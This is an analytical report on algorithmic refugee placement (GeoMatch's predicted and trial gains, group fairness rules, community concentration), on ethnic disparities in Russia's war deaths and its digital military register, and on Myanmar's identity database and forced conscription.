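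Using the same model to choose placements and estimate their results can easily exaggerate the gain. Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in each of ten towns, but the model's estimates range from 20% to 40%. The optimiser picks the town with the 40% estimate, so the predicted gain is ten percentage points when the real gain is zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated refugees for whom no assignment could beat a random one, and the developers' method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published predictions of the gains from GeoMatch and Annie had ranged from 22% to 75%.

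GeoMatch's developers had seen this criticism before publication and re-estimated the American gains in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). One method used only the real outcomes of refugees whom officers had happened to send where the software would have. On the 2018 data, it gave a gain of 14 points, close to the original 13, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 29. With newer models and a slightly different set of refugees, the gain was 4 points, with an interval from −7 to 16. Methods that also used the model's predictions gave narrower intervals. The original American figure may therefore have been about right, but these data could not establish that.

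The Swiss trial is much better evidence. From January 2020 to June 2023, the authority randomly gave each case either GeoMatch's recommendation or a random canton that satisfied the same quotas. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had been used. The analysis covers 2,000 cases, mostly young men from Afghanistan and Turkey. The main measure was the share of their first three years that adults spent in work, which GeoMatch increased from 22.3% to 24.5%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain, 0.05 to 4.33 percentage points, only just excludes zero. The gain grew over time. The table compares employment after about three years with the 2018 prediction.

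| | Without GeoMatch | With GeoMatch | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction made in 2018 | 15% | 26% | 11 | 73% |
| Trial result | 44.8% | 49.4% | 4.6 | 10% |

The trial achieved a little under half of the predicted gain in percentage points. The relative gains differ more because far more refugees in the trial would have found work anyway. The trial also faced harder conditions than the 2018 calculation, which had no nationality quotas, assigned a whole year's arrivals at once, and used a model with more inputs. Refugees placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no detectable benefit, while those placed in 2022 and 2023 showed a gain of 3.9 points on the main measure. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to the pandemic, which made older employment data a poor guide. They had warned of this problem in their plan for the trial but had not planned to compare these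 periods.

An agency deciding whether to buy such a tool should expect something like the trial result. The gain is still worthwhile, since the software costs an estimated 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and saves the state about 1,300.

Officers in the trial had the final decision, but they followed about 97% of the recommendations, whether these came from GeoMatch or were random. They may have lacked the information to tell a good recommendation from a poor one.

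### Which groups lose out

Bansak and colleagues do not break down the trial's effect by nationality, so it could have helped some groups much more than others. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with 50 places each. Members of group A have a 90% chance of work in location 1 and 70% in location 2. For group B the chances are 20% and 10%. Sending all of A to location 1 and all of B to location 2 gives the highest expected number of people in work, 50. Group B's chances would double in location 1, but group A gains more from being there, 20 percentage points compared with 10.

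The researchers then used real data from 2016: 1,175 cases from a large American agency, grouped by 26 countries of origin, and 1,543 from the Netherlands, grouped by age or education. They applied three fairness rules, each of which sets a minimum for a group's average predicted chance of work:

- The random rule requires that a group do at least as well as it would on average under random placement.
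- The proportionally optimised rule gives each group a share of every location's places in proportion to its size. The minimum is the best result the group could achieve with those places.
- The MaxMin rule finds the highest average that the worst-off group could reach, and sets that as the minimum for every group.

In the two-group example, the random and proportionally optimised rules both require employment rates of 80% for group A and 15% for group B. Meeting them means splitting each location evenly between the groups, which gets 47.5 people into work. MaxMin requires 20% for B, so all of B must go to location 1 and the total falls to 45.

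The fairness ratio is a group's average predicted chance divided by the minimum that the fairness rule sets for that group. If group B's average is 10%, its ratio is 0.67 under the random rule and 0.5 under MaxMin.

Pure employment maximisation met the random rule for most of the real groups, apart from some small ones. It did worse on the stricter rules. Under MaxMin, the two oldest age brackets in the Netherlands fell well short, as did one of the less educated groups and several American groups defined by country of origin. Under the proportionally optimised rule, three of the 26 origin groups missed their minimum in all 50 simulations. One had fewer than ten members and an average ratio of 0.59. The other two had ratios of 0.83 and 0.82, and one of these was among the largest groups, with more than 100 arrivals. The study does not name the countries. Random placement often failed these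 rules too, so keeping the old system would not have made the results fair.

To correct the shortfalls, Freund and colleagues multiply a disadvantaged group's predicted chances by an "amplifier" before making the deduction for using up a place. Doubling group B's chances in the example would make location 1 worth 20 points to B, the same as to A. A more cautious version also reserves places for small groups. Under it, the smallest of the three disadvantaged groups always met its minimum, and when the other two missed theirs, they still reached 97% or 98% of it. Another large group, which had rarely missed its minimum before, now often fell about 2% short.

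The correction lowered employment only slightly. In the simulations, pure maximisation achieved 98% to 99% of the best possible employment, and the cautious version 95% to 99%. On the actual sequence of American arrivals, the correction lowered the result by up to three percentage points, from 92% to 89%. Random placement achieved only 67% in the American simulations and 46% in the Dutch ones, so an agency that adopts the optimiser can add the correction and still keep most of the gain over random placement.

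All these figures depend on the model's predictions, which the study treats as exact. As with the US military's promotion records, a ratio could look fair even if the model underestimates one nationality everywhere. The software also needs data on each person's origin to make the correction.

### Settling people together or apart

Governments disperse refugees to share costs, relieve housing shortages and prevent ethnic enclaves. But there is good evidence that living near people of the same origin helps refugees in the job market. Bansak and colleagues cite earlier Swiss research finding that a 10% larger community of compatriots in a canton raised a refugee's chance of having a job three years after arrival by about 0.3 percentage points. In *Ethnic Enclaves and the Economic Success of Immigrants* (2003), Per-Anders Edin, Peter Fredriksson and Olof Åslund found that among refugees Sweden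 had dispersed, the less skilled earned about 13% more if the concentration of their ethnic group in their area was one standard deviation higher.

In a 2012 study of refugees in American cities, the economist Lori Beaman reported that having more established compatriots nearby improved newcomers' job prospects, while having more recently arrived ones worsened them, presumably because recent arrivals competed for the same jobs.

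Dispersal may have long-term advantages. Michele Battisti, Giovanni Peri and Agnese Romiti found that immigrants in Germany who started out among more compatriots found work sooner but invested less in education and training. Alexander Danzer and colleagues reported in *Growing Up in Ethnic Enclaves* (2022) that the children of guest workers in Germany spoke worse German and were more likely to leave school without a qualification if they grew up in areas with more people of their own origin. A system that maximises employment after 90 days, the period used in the American data, would take into account the early help from compatriots but not these later disadvantages.

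Refugees may not want to live among compatriots whose ethnic group or clan persecuted them, and a nationality field would not show this.

### How placement shapes communities

Small differences in predicted employment can determine where a community grows. Suppose 100 refugees of one nationality arrive each year in a country with two towns. Eastbury has 300 people of that nationality and Westbury has 100. The model predicts that 31% of the newcomers would find work in Eastbury and 30% in Westbury, and that other refugees would do equally well in both. If Eastbury has enough room, the optimiser sends all 100 there every year. After three years, Eastbury has 600 people of this nationality and Westbury still has 100. An even split would have produced 450 and 250.

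Nobody in this example decided to create an ethnic district. The optimiser maximised employment, and a gap of one point led to the same placements as a gap of twenty would have. If the larger community then helps newcomers find jobs, a retrained model will favour Eastbury more strongly. The Swiss authority retrained its models roughly every three months.

Switzerland's nationality quotas prevented GeoMatch from concentrating nationalities in particular cantons. For example, it could choose which Afghans went to Geneva, but not increase the number of Afghans there. The distribution of Afghans, Turks and others across cantons was almost identical in the two halves of the trial. Bansak and colleagues point out that the quotas ruled out some useful matches. Earlier studies found that refugees' employment over five years more than doubled when they were placed on the side of the French–German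 language border where they knew the language. Relaxing the quotas to allow such placements would also sort people by origin, since refugees who already speak French come mostly from certain countries.

The quotas don't cover ethnic groups within a nationality. Refugees from Turkey include both Kurds and Turks, and GeoMatch used native language as an input. It could therefore send Kurdish speakers to one set of cantons and Turkish speakers to another while keeping the number of Turkish citizens in each canton the same. There is no evidence that this happened. A check by nationality would miss it, but the authority could look for it by comparing the languages of the refugees in each canton.

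A government that uses such a system has to choose how concentrated it wants communities to be, because an optimiser without a limit on concentration will place refugees by predicted employment alone. A quota or cap at least makes the government's choice public.

### Consent, preferences and refusal

The Swiss authority does not ask refugees where they want to live. It makes narrow exceptions for close family ties, health needs and unaccompanied children. Under the country's Asylum Act, asylum seekers can challenge their canton assignment only on the ground that it violates family unity. The law also restricts moves between cantons, and in the trial's control group, only about 5% of cases had anyone living outside the assigned canton within three years.

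Other countries allow more freedom, but refugees who use it can lose support. Refugees in the United States may move wherever they like, but can lose help from the local agency if they do. In the Netherlands, those who turn down suitable housing can lose their place in a reception centre.

Stanford's ethics board waived informed consent for the Swiss trial because the experiment was part of routine placement and used administrative records. A reasonable argument for the waiver is that refugees in the trial lost no choice they would otherwise have had. But an authority can tell people about such an experiment without spoiling it, as long as nobody learns which kind of recommendation they received.

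Software could also account for refugees' preferences. In *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2022), Avidit Acharya, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller proposed letting refugees choose in turn, as long as average predicted employment can still reach a set minimum. In the example of the three families, suppose family 1 chooses first and wants Northtown. The predicted number of families in work would then be 1.05. If the agency requires at least 1.00, family 1 can go to Northtown, but if it requires 1.10, family 1 has to go to Southtown.

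The agency would have to choose the minimum openly. Refugees could weigh things that the employment model leaves out, such as schools, safety or distance from people they fear. If most families want to live near compatriots, their preferences could concentrate communities, so a state that wants dispersal would still need a limit. But families would have some say in whether they live among people of their own origin.

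## Russia: unequal war deaths and the digital call-up register

Some of Russia's ethnic minorities have lost several times as many men in the war in Ukraine as their share of the population would predict. Most of the gap is between regions rather than between ethnic groups within a region, so it is hard to tell whether the state picked these men for their ethnicity or recruited most heavily in the poor regions where they live. Since 2025 Russia has had a nationwide digital call-up register, which could make sorting by ethnicity easier, although leaked documents indicate that staff still choose by hand whom to summon.

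### Counting the dead by name

The Russian government does not publish the ethnic makeup of its army or its losses. *Ethnic and regional inequalities in Russian military fatalities in Ukraine* (Bessudnov 2023) therefore uses a list of 20,253 soldiers killed between 24 February 2022 and 12 April 2023. Volunteers working with BBC News Russian and the news site Mediazona compiled the list from death notices posted online by families, schools, newspapers and local governments. It gave each soldier's name and region, but not his ethnicity.

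Bessudnov, a sociologist, inferred ethnicity from first names and surnames with a machine-learning classifier that was 92% accurate across 15 large ethnic groups. The classifier cannot separate Russians from Ukrainians and Belarusians, and it counts many Chuvash, Mordvins, Udmurts and Mari as Slavs because they have Russian names.

The study calculated each group's relative risk by dividing its share of the dead by its share of men aged roughly 20 to 44. A relative risk of 1 means the group died in proportion to its numbers.

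| Group, judged by name | Share of the dead | Share of men | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Ukrainian or Belarusian | 81.2% | 80.5% | 1.01 |
| North Caucasus peoples | 5.8% | 6.5% | 0.89 |
| Bashkir or Tatar | 5.2% | 4.8% | 1.08 |
| Buryat | 1.6% | 0.4% | 3.83 |
| Tuvan | 1.0% | 0.2% | 4.68 |
| Others | 5.2% | 7.6% | 0.68 |

The large excess of deaths in these figures is among Buryats and Tuvans, two peoples of eastern Siberia who live near the Mongolian border. The figures do not support the common claim that Russia uses its minorities in general as cannon fodder.

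### Buryats and their Russian neighbours

Buryatia and Tuva had the highest war death rates in the country, at 231 and 249 per 100,000 working-age men. Moscow had the lowest, at 3.1. Bessudnov compared men within the same region to separate the effect of ethnicity from that of region. In Buryatia, where most people are ethnic Russians, 37.9% of the dead had non-Slavic names, against 36.1% of young men. The relative risk for men with non-Slavic names was therefore 1.05, compared with 3.83 for Buryats across Russia. About 400 of the 643 dead from Buryatia had Slavic names. Some of them were probably Buryats with Russian names, so the true relative risk may be somewhat above 1.05.

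Most other regions with large minorities also had figures close to 1. Astrakhan, which has many Kazakhs and Tatars, was the main exception on the high side, at 1.37. Tatarstan's figure was 0.73, meaning that Slavs were over-represented.

Bessudnov then compared 83 regions. Each extra percentage point of people living below the subsistence level was associated with 2.6 more deaths per 100,000 men. Once the calculation included poverty, the non-Russian share of a region's population made no measurable difference. Bessudnov concluded that economic inequality between regions appeared to drive the disparities.

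The comparison between regions is weaker evidence than the one within Buryatia. Poverty and ethnic makeup together accounted for only 9% of the variation in death rates. Within the margin of error, a region with a 60% non-Russian population could have had anywhere from about 20 fewer to about 20 more deaths per 100,000 men than an equally poor region with 10%. The median region lost about 50 per 100,000. Poverty does not explain every high death rate either, since Magadan and Sakhalin, which earn a lot from gold, oil and gas, had two of the eight highest.

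The comparison within Buryatia makes it unlikely that officials there sent Buryats to their deaths much more often than Russians. It does not explain why Buryatia as a whole lost so many men. It also does not rule out that the Kremlin chose the region because Buryats live there, since the region's Russians would then have died at much the same rate as its Buryats.

### Lenton's opposite result

Lenton's *Who is dying for the «Russian World»?*, which covers the first six weeks of the war, found instead that a region's ethnic makeup explained its losses better than its wealth did. The BBC had found names and regions for 1,083 of the 1,351 deaths that Russia had officially confirmed. An ethnic Russian share 20 percentage points higher was associated with 0.26 fewer deaths per 100,000 residents, or about four fewer in a region of 1.5 million. The same reduction was associated with about $5,000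 more in GDP per head, roughly the difference between the poorest North Caucasus regions and the national average.

The two studies cover different stages of the war, and the makeup of the Russian army changed as the war went on. Most of the soldiers killed early on were professionals, and Bessudnov thinks Buryats and North Caucasus peoples were well represented in the combat units that attacked first. Mobilised reservists and prisoners joined later. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the share of Slavic names among the dead rose from around 75% to around 85%.

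The studies also measure wealth differently. Lenton used GDP per head, which can be high in an oil region whose villagers are poor. Bessudnov's poverty rate is probably a better guide to how many young men would join up for the pay.

Lenton also had reason to doubt the official data, which included no deaths from Moscow and two from Chechnya. By April 2023 the volunteers had found 125 from Moscow and 193 from Chechnya. In Astrakhan, non-Russians made up 80% of the deaths in Lenton's data but 49% of those in Bessudnov's. Lenton suggested that officials might be more willing to disclose minority deaths, partly because they are harder to hide in small communities and carry less political risk there.

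The volunteers' list is also incomplete, and covered about half of the dead if a leaked American estimate is right. Bessudnov compared regional death rates with how often people searched online for "payments for the killed", and found a fairly strong correlation of 0.61. This suggests that the regional pattern is real, but it does not establish that families of different ethnic groups within a region were equally likely to post a death notice.

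### Vyushkova and the small northern peoples

Maria Vyushkova, a chemist and Buryat activist, has counted minority deaths since the start of the invasion. *Russia's Ethnic Minority Casualties of the 2022 Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), written with her colleague Sherkhonov, found that Buryats, Tuvans and Kazakhs were clearly over-represented. She and Bessudnov agree that Buryats and Tuvans have suffered unusually heavy losses, but disagree about why and about how to infer ethnicity.

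Vyushkova and her volunteers read each obituary and look at the photograph, the soldier's home and the language in which relatives comment. She told Latypova (2025), in *‘Extermination of Entire Nations’*, that nobody could automate this. Her method is slow and depends on judgement, but it can identify minority soldiers with Russian names, whom the classifier misses.

That matters most for the small Indigenous peoples of the north and Far East. According to figures she gave for The Moscow Times' *2 Years Into Ukraine War, Russia’s Ethnic Minorities Disproportionately Killed in Battle*, the Chukchi and other small peoples of Chukotka made up 0.09% of the dead. They number 17,044, so their share of the dead was nearly eight times their share of the population. If she worked from the 45,123 deaths known at the time, 0.09% is about 40 men. A few misread obituaries would change the ratio but not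 remove the excess.

Vyushkova sees poverty as part of the explanation for the unequal deaths, since Buryatia has many military bases and few other jobs for young men. But she asks why people accept that an Indigenous person should be poorer than a Russian. If discrimination helped to make Buryatia poor, adjusting for poverty removes some of that injustice from the result. This is a good objection to treating an adjusted figure as proof of fairness, though it is not evidence that recruiters selected men by ethnicity.

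She also accuses the Kremlin of fighting the war with groups that politically active Russians "won't feel sorry for". The mobilisation of September 2022 is the best test of whether such a policy exists, because officials chose whom to summon. Activists estimated that up to 5,000 men in Buryatia received a summons in the first 24 hours. In Gvasuki, a Far Eastern village of 210 people, officials reportedly drafted as many as 14 men. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *War of words* (2023) cites Bessudnov's finding that, on average, the state mobilised a larger share of minorities than of ethnic Russians. But the higher rate could again come from the regions where minorities live, and a few badly hit villages are not enough to show a national policy.

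### How quotas and pay can produce the same pattern

Suppose a country has a rich region, where 5% of men belong to a minority, and a poor one, where 40% do. The army recruits 2 men per 1,000 in the rich region and 10 per 1,000 in the poor one. Within each region, it recruits minority men at the same rate as other men.

| | Rich region | Poor region | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
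| Minority men | 45,000 | 40,000 | 85,000 (8.5%) |
| Recruits | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Minority recruits | 90 | 400 | 490 (17.5%) |

The minority supplies about twice its share of recruits, although no order mentions the minority. A uniform signing bonus could cause this if it attracted five times as many men in the poor region, and so could a higher quota for a region with many trained reservists. But a minister who wanted to spare the majority could set the same quota and produce the same table. Researchers would need to know how the ministry set the quotas to tell these cases apart.

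Russia keeps its enlistment quotas secret, and Bessudnov could not test their effect. They do seem to exist. In leaked recordings of government meetings that activists released in November 2023, officials in the republic of Sakha admitted missing the quota the Kremlin had set. The evidence for the role of money is better. The Kennan Institute describes Buryatia as one of Russia's poorest regions, where the army is among the largest and most stable employers and offers housing and mortgages as well as pay. Large signing bonuses are more tempting there than in Moscow.

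Volunteers and mobilised men raise different concerns. A state that offers everyone the same enlistment bonus exploits poverty, whereas one that calls up more men from minority villages is itself choosing who serves. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using death lists that mix volunteers with mobilised men.

### The pattern since 2023

The gap in war death rates between Buryatia and Moscow has narrowed but remains very large. The Washington Times (2025) cites London School of Economics figures of 252 deaths per 100,000 residents in Buryatia and 9.2 in Moscow, a ratio of 27 to 1. The ratio was about 75 to 1 in Bessudnov's data, which used working-age men as the base.

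Losses have also shifted west. Vyushkova told Latypova in February 2025 that Bashkortostan and Tatarstan now had some of the highest numbers of dead and were losing men at well above the average rate. In Bessudnov's earlier data, Tatarstan had ranked 75th of 85 regions. A change in where the army found volunteers could account for both periods, whereas a policy of singling out Tatars would not by itself explain why they were spared at first.

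Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Older Russian Men and Ethnic Minorities Disproportionately Dying in Kremlin's War* (2025) used a larger list of nearly 175,000 names. Buryatia had almost three times as many deaths as expected for its population, and the neighbouring Zabaykalsky region had 2.48 times as many. Most people in Zabaykalsky are ethnic Russians, so its losses fit a regional explanation better than an ethnic one.

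The same article estimates that Ahiska Turks, a people whom Stalin deported from Georgia in 1944, are over-represented among the dead by about 800%. The 25 most common Ahiska names in old census records appear on 0.48% of the entries, while Ahiska Turks number about 90,000, or roughly 0.06% of Russia's population. But the article compares the share of entries with these names to the share of Russians who are Ahiska Turks, and other Muslims may have the same names. If 0.48% of all Russian men have one of them, men with these names are not over-represented among the dead. Asylum seekers told the article's author that recruiters targeted Ahiska Turks. Their accounts deserve investigation, but the name count adds little support.

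A high mobilisation rate does not necessarily lead to a high death rate. Espreso's *Russia's ethnic minorities face extinction as Ukraine war claims disproportionate toll* (2026), which relays a military commentator's analysis, reports that Russia mobilised 1.66% of men in Sakha in 2022, yet Sakha's death rate in Bessudnov's data was below the median. Deaths also depend on where the army sends people, and Russia publishes no data on the ethnic makeup of its combat units.

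### Naturalised migrants

The authorities have more openly targeted migrants and recently naturalised men from Central Asia, and The Moscow Times reported in 2024 that efforts to enlist them were increasing. In June that year Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, said that officers had caught more than 30,000 new citizens who had not registered for military service and had sent about 10,000 of them to the war zone. A law passed in August 2024 allowed the state to revoke acquired citizenship for failure to register.

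Russian officials treat naturalised men unequally by concentrating raids on them and threatening them with a penalty that citizens by birth do not face. Checking whether these men have registered is not discriminatory in itself, because they owe the same service as other citizens. The law does not name an ethnic group, but many new citizens come from Central Asia, so a record of naturalisation is a good proxy for origin. Officials deliberately use that record to select people, but nobody has shown that they select Buryats or Tuvans by a record of their background.

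### The electronic military register

Russia's parliament approved the digital register in April 2023, the month Bessudnov's data end, so the register cannot have caused the disparities in that study. It became fully operational nationwide in May 2025. The main evidence about its design comes from documents that hackers took from one of its developers, Mikord. According to IStories' *What We Learned from a Hacker Attack on the Russian Military Registry* (2025), the system can hold data on 25 million people, with more than 300 fields for each.

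Much of the register's information passes through a database run by the Federal Tax Service, to which other agencies send records of education, work, marriage, children, illness and property. *Electronic military register*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), also lists police, court, tax and pension records. Officials can also use the register to find men who have moved. Meduza's *Russia’s military registry now knows where draft-age men actually live* (2026) describes a reservist from the Komi Republic whose real address appeared in the register although he had given it only to a clinic and the traffic police.

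Enlistment offices can now serve a summons by placing it in the register. EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* sets out what follows under the law:

1. The man may not leave Russia from the day the summons enters the register.
2. After seven days the summons counts as delivered, whether or not he has read it.
3. If he has not appeared within 20 days of the date on the summons, he may not drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or register as a sole trader.

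Enforcement began later than the law suggests. In October 2025 a lawyer for conscientious objectors told the EU agency that only the travel ban was being enforced, and the leaked documents indicated that even this was not yet automatic. By March 2026 conscripts were receiving automatic bans, according to Kohanets's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons*. *Ловушка на границе* (24 Kanal, 2026) reported in September that rights groups had received more than 70 appeals about travel bans in two weeks, some from men who had never received a summons. *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reported that a reservist from the Rostov region could not leave the country because the register showed the wrong status for his summons.

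Such mistakes are harder to correct if a man cannot send someone to argue for him. Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) reports that notaries in Moscow and the Samara region refused to authorise representatives to act for conscripts at enlistment offices and draft boards.

The register now serves a year-round draft. Since January 2026, medical examinations and draft boards have run every month, although the army still sends conscripts to their units in two seasons (Галустян, 2026, *С 1 октября стартует осенний призыв*). The state could also use the register for another mobilisation, an idea President Putin dismissed as "complete nonsense" in September. The register's technical specification of August 2024 allows an unlimited number of mobilisation summonses.

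The digital register could reduce ethnic inequality or worsen it. Paper summonses were easier to avoid in a big city than in a village where everyone knew where a man lived. If the register makes men as easy to reach in Moscow as in Buryatia, it could spread the burden more evenly, provided the regional quotas allow it. But men in remote northern settlements with poor internet access may miss an electronic summons and learn of it only when the penalties begin.

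### Who chooses, and whether ethnicity is on file

According to the leaked documents, enlistment staff pick the men by hand, an official signs the summonses electronically, and the system has no mechanism to automate the choice. A dashboard for the defence minister counts the people who meet set criteria for mobilisation, such as men aged 30 to 50 with fewer than five children under 16. It estimates how many people the state could call on but does not select individuals. Danish Immigration Service and Swedish Migration Agency's *Russia* (2025) reports that, after call-up, military representatives select conscripts for placement according to need or technical expertise.

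IStories and the EU agency name only some of the register's 300 fields. Neither mentions ethnicity, but the register may still record it. Russia removed ethnic nationality from its internal passports in 1997, whereas Kazakhstan still writes it on the lists that accompany conscripts to their units.

A planned module of the register would make any bias harder to find. The developers designed it to let defence ministry operators delete people whom the security services want to protect, disguise their records or cancel their summonses. The module would keep no log of these changes. Officials could therefore also hide other well-connected men, and an auditor comparing summons rates between ethnic groups would not know who was missing.

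As in Kazakhstan, staff could guess many men's ethnicity from their names without an ethnicity field. If they ran a classifier like Bessudnov's on the whole register and it kept its 92% accuracy, it would misclassify about 2 million of the 25 million people. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Bessudnov's study used the same technique to reveal a disparity that the government had not disclosed. Neither researchers nor recruiters could easily use it to identify members of peoples with mostly Russian names, such as the Chuvash and the Komi.

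## Myanmar: identity databases and forced conscription

Myanmar's army takes many of its conscripts by force, and police check travellers against a national database to find deserters and political opponents. The army has also conscripted thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom the state denies full citizenship. There is good evidence for these practices, but not for the fear that software already scores people by ethnicity.

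The army seized power in February 2021 and has since fought resistance groups across much of the country. After losing a lot of territory, it began enforcing a 2010 conscription law in February 2024. The Danish Immigration Service's *Myanmar* (2025) reports that the law makes men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27 liable for two years' service, or up to five in a state of emergency. The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, became civilian president in April 2026, but repression has worsened since, according to ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026).

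### What identity papers record

Most citizens have a Citizenship Scrutiny Card, which lists their ethnicity and religion. The card number begins with codes for the state or region and the township of registration. In places such as Chin State, where most people belong to one ethnic group, the number alone indicates ethnicity fairly well.

The religion entry on soldiers' cards may affect their careers. The Chin Human Rights Organization told the Danish Immigration Service that the army bars Christians from promotion and that some Chin soldiers have changed their entry to "Buddhist".

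A 1982 law gives full citizenship mainly to members of ethnic groups that the state considers to have settled in the country before 1823. The official list of 135 groups leaves out the Rohingya. Few Rohingya have obtained citizenship or identity cards, and those who have often paid bribes. Stateless Rohingya need a permit to leave their township.

In November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's top court, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), covers the citizenship rules and lists legal discrimination among the factors relevant to genocidal intent. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair (AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026)). The case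 was about events before the coup and was not about conscription.

### The database and the checkpoints

In 2022 the immigration ministry began copying paper identity records into a national database, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025). The ministry says it has digitised the records of 52 million people, nearly the whole population, and 13 million household files. Htaike Htaike Aung's *Myanmar Military Junta's Increasingly Powerful Surveillance Ecosystem Over Four Years* (2025) reports that the 52 million records came from software for biographical details, so Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* seems to be mistaken in describing them as biometric. The ministry collects fingerprints, face images and iris scans separately, and said it had registered 7 million people this way by August 2023.

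Many of the records are unreliable. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that staff often had to guess what was written on the paper forms. A digital census in October 2024 reached about 32 million people and missed an estimated 19 million.

Officials have screened people against the database at passport offices and airports since at least 2023, and police started doing so at road checkpoints in March 2025. The tool is usually called the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS), and it also runs in hotels and guest houses.

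Police made 1,657 arrests with the system between 7 March and 21 May 2025. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, attributes this figure to the military without naming a region, but Frontier Myanmar traces it to the police of Mandalay Region alone. That would be about 22 arrests a day in one region, so the national total was presumably higher. Those arrested included alleged criminals and deserters, but the figure has no breakdown by ethnicity.

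No comparable arrest total exists for 2026. In February the Spring Revolution Database, a project that collects evidence of war crimes, said the system held data on about 50,000 targeted people (Mizzima, *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system*, 2026). Fulcrum gives the same number, possibly from the same source. In July ACLED reported that targeted arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, were most common in Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay, where the military has tight control.

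### Facial recognition or a list of names

Human Rights Myanmar describes PSMS as a combination of AI, digital identity cards and facial recognition that can identify someone from their face alone. Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were in practice only checking personal details against the database by hand. As of June 2025, the military had not commented on the technology.

The best documentary evidence concerns the system's purpose. Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* reports that an order sent to local offices in Mandalay Region and southern Shan State confirmed the system's use against deserters, fugitives and activists. The table compares the evidence for the main claims.

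| Claim | Kind of evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The system helps to catch deserters, fugitives and activists | Document | The order to local offices, as reported by the press |
| It led to 1,657 arrests | Official figure | Mandalay police, as reported by the press |
| Officials type in or scan identity cards | Witnesses | Travellers in Mon and Shan States |
| It recognises faces at checkpoints | Mostly inference | Campaign groups |
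| Huawei or Russian developers supplied it | Conflicting reports | Burmese media and opposition groups |
| It holds the data of 50,000 targeted people | Unexplained claim | The Spring Revolution Database |

In May 2025 a bus passenger near Mawlamyine, the capital of Mon State, watched a policeman enter details from people's cards into a tablet. At a border bridge in Shan State, an officer entered a man's card number and showed him the result, "Black List". Soldiers in Mon State used their phones to look up another traveller's number (Burma News International's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*). None of these witnesses describes a camera identifying anyone.

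Htaike Htaike Aung writes only that PSMS is "assessed to be" a combination of facial recognition and networked cameras. Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026), in *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, mention reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints but say the system's full impact is difficult to measure.

Both descriptions may be partly right. Myanmar's large cities have Chinese-made cameras that can recognise faces, and an airport may have better equipment than a rural checkpoint. But a security industry insider told Fulcrum that the authorities had not fully integrated the system and still used watchlists compiled by hand. The evidence so far suggests that checkpoint officers mostly look up names and numbers on a list.

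Someone trying to avoid arrest with a convincing false card might get past a database check but not a face match. The database check has also created a business for brokers with official contacts. One teacher who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement, a mass refusal to work for the military government, paid a broker 70,000 kyat (about $16) to find out whether the database marked him for arrest, which it did not.

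### Quotas, raids and substitutes

The army relies heavily on local officials to find conscripts. It sets each village, ward or township a quota in proportion to its population, according to Radio Free Asia's *Modern day slavery* (2026). Ward and village administrators must register every household and record its members' ages. Richer families can buy their way out, so the burden falls less evenly than it would in a fair draw from those lists.

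Radio Free Asia interviewed more than 30 families who said traffickers had sold their relatives into the army. A substitute conscript costs at least 10 million kyat (about $2,500), and a healthy one up to 30 million. One young man from near Yangon disappeared after a friend offered him work loading building materials for 40,000 kyat a day. The Danish Immigration Service heard in 2025 that hiring a substitute was no longer possible, but Radio Free Asia's later investigation suggests that the trade continued.

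Some families pay bribes after an arrest instead, and some villages pay a monthly fine, typically 5 million kyat. The army's deputy commander publicly acknowledged corruption in recruitment in March 2025.

Soldiers and police also seize people from their homes, buses and streets. In Hpa-An, the capital of Karen State, they mainly target casual labourers, masons, shop workers and commuters, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Steps Up Conscription-Related Abductions of Young People in Hpa-An*. Khin Yi Yi Zaw (2026) reported in *An army of unwilling soldiers* that ten men escaped on 25 November 2026 from a school in central Myanmar where soldiers and militiamen had been holding 22 people for military service. The UN verified that the army recruited 482 children in 2024.

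The 30th batch of conscripts was in training that November. Monitors estimate about 5,000 people per batch, which would total roughly 150,000. Conscripts often go straight to the front. A leaked roster from July 2026 lists 109 forced conscripts among the 152 people one battalion had deployed (Burma News International's *Conscripts Make Up Over 70 Percent of Myanmar Junta's Frontline Troops*).

The monitoring group Unlawful Conscription Watch counted 32,974 people forcibly conscripted between May 2025 and May 2026, including 9,434 in Mandalay Region and 3,993 from Rakhine State (Burma News International's *Nearly 4,000 people from Arakan State reportedly conscripted by junta*). Based on 2014 census populations, that is about 153 per 100,000 people in Mandalay, 125 in Rakhine and 64 nationwide. These rates are rough because the group counts only the cases it hears about and many people have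 moved since 2014.

Mandalay's population is mostly Bamar, the country's majority group. The Danish Immigration Service reports that the army conscripts Bamar people most heavily. This may simply be because they make up about two-thirds of the population and mostly live in areas the army controls.

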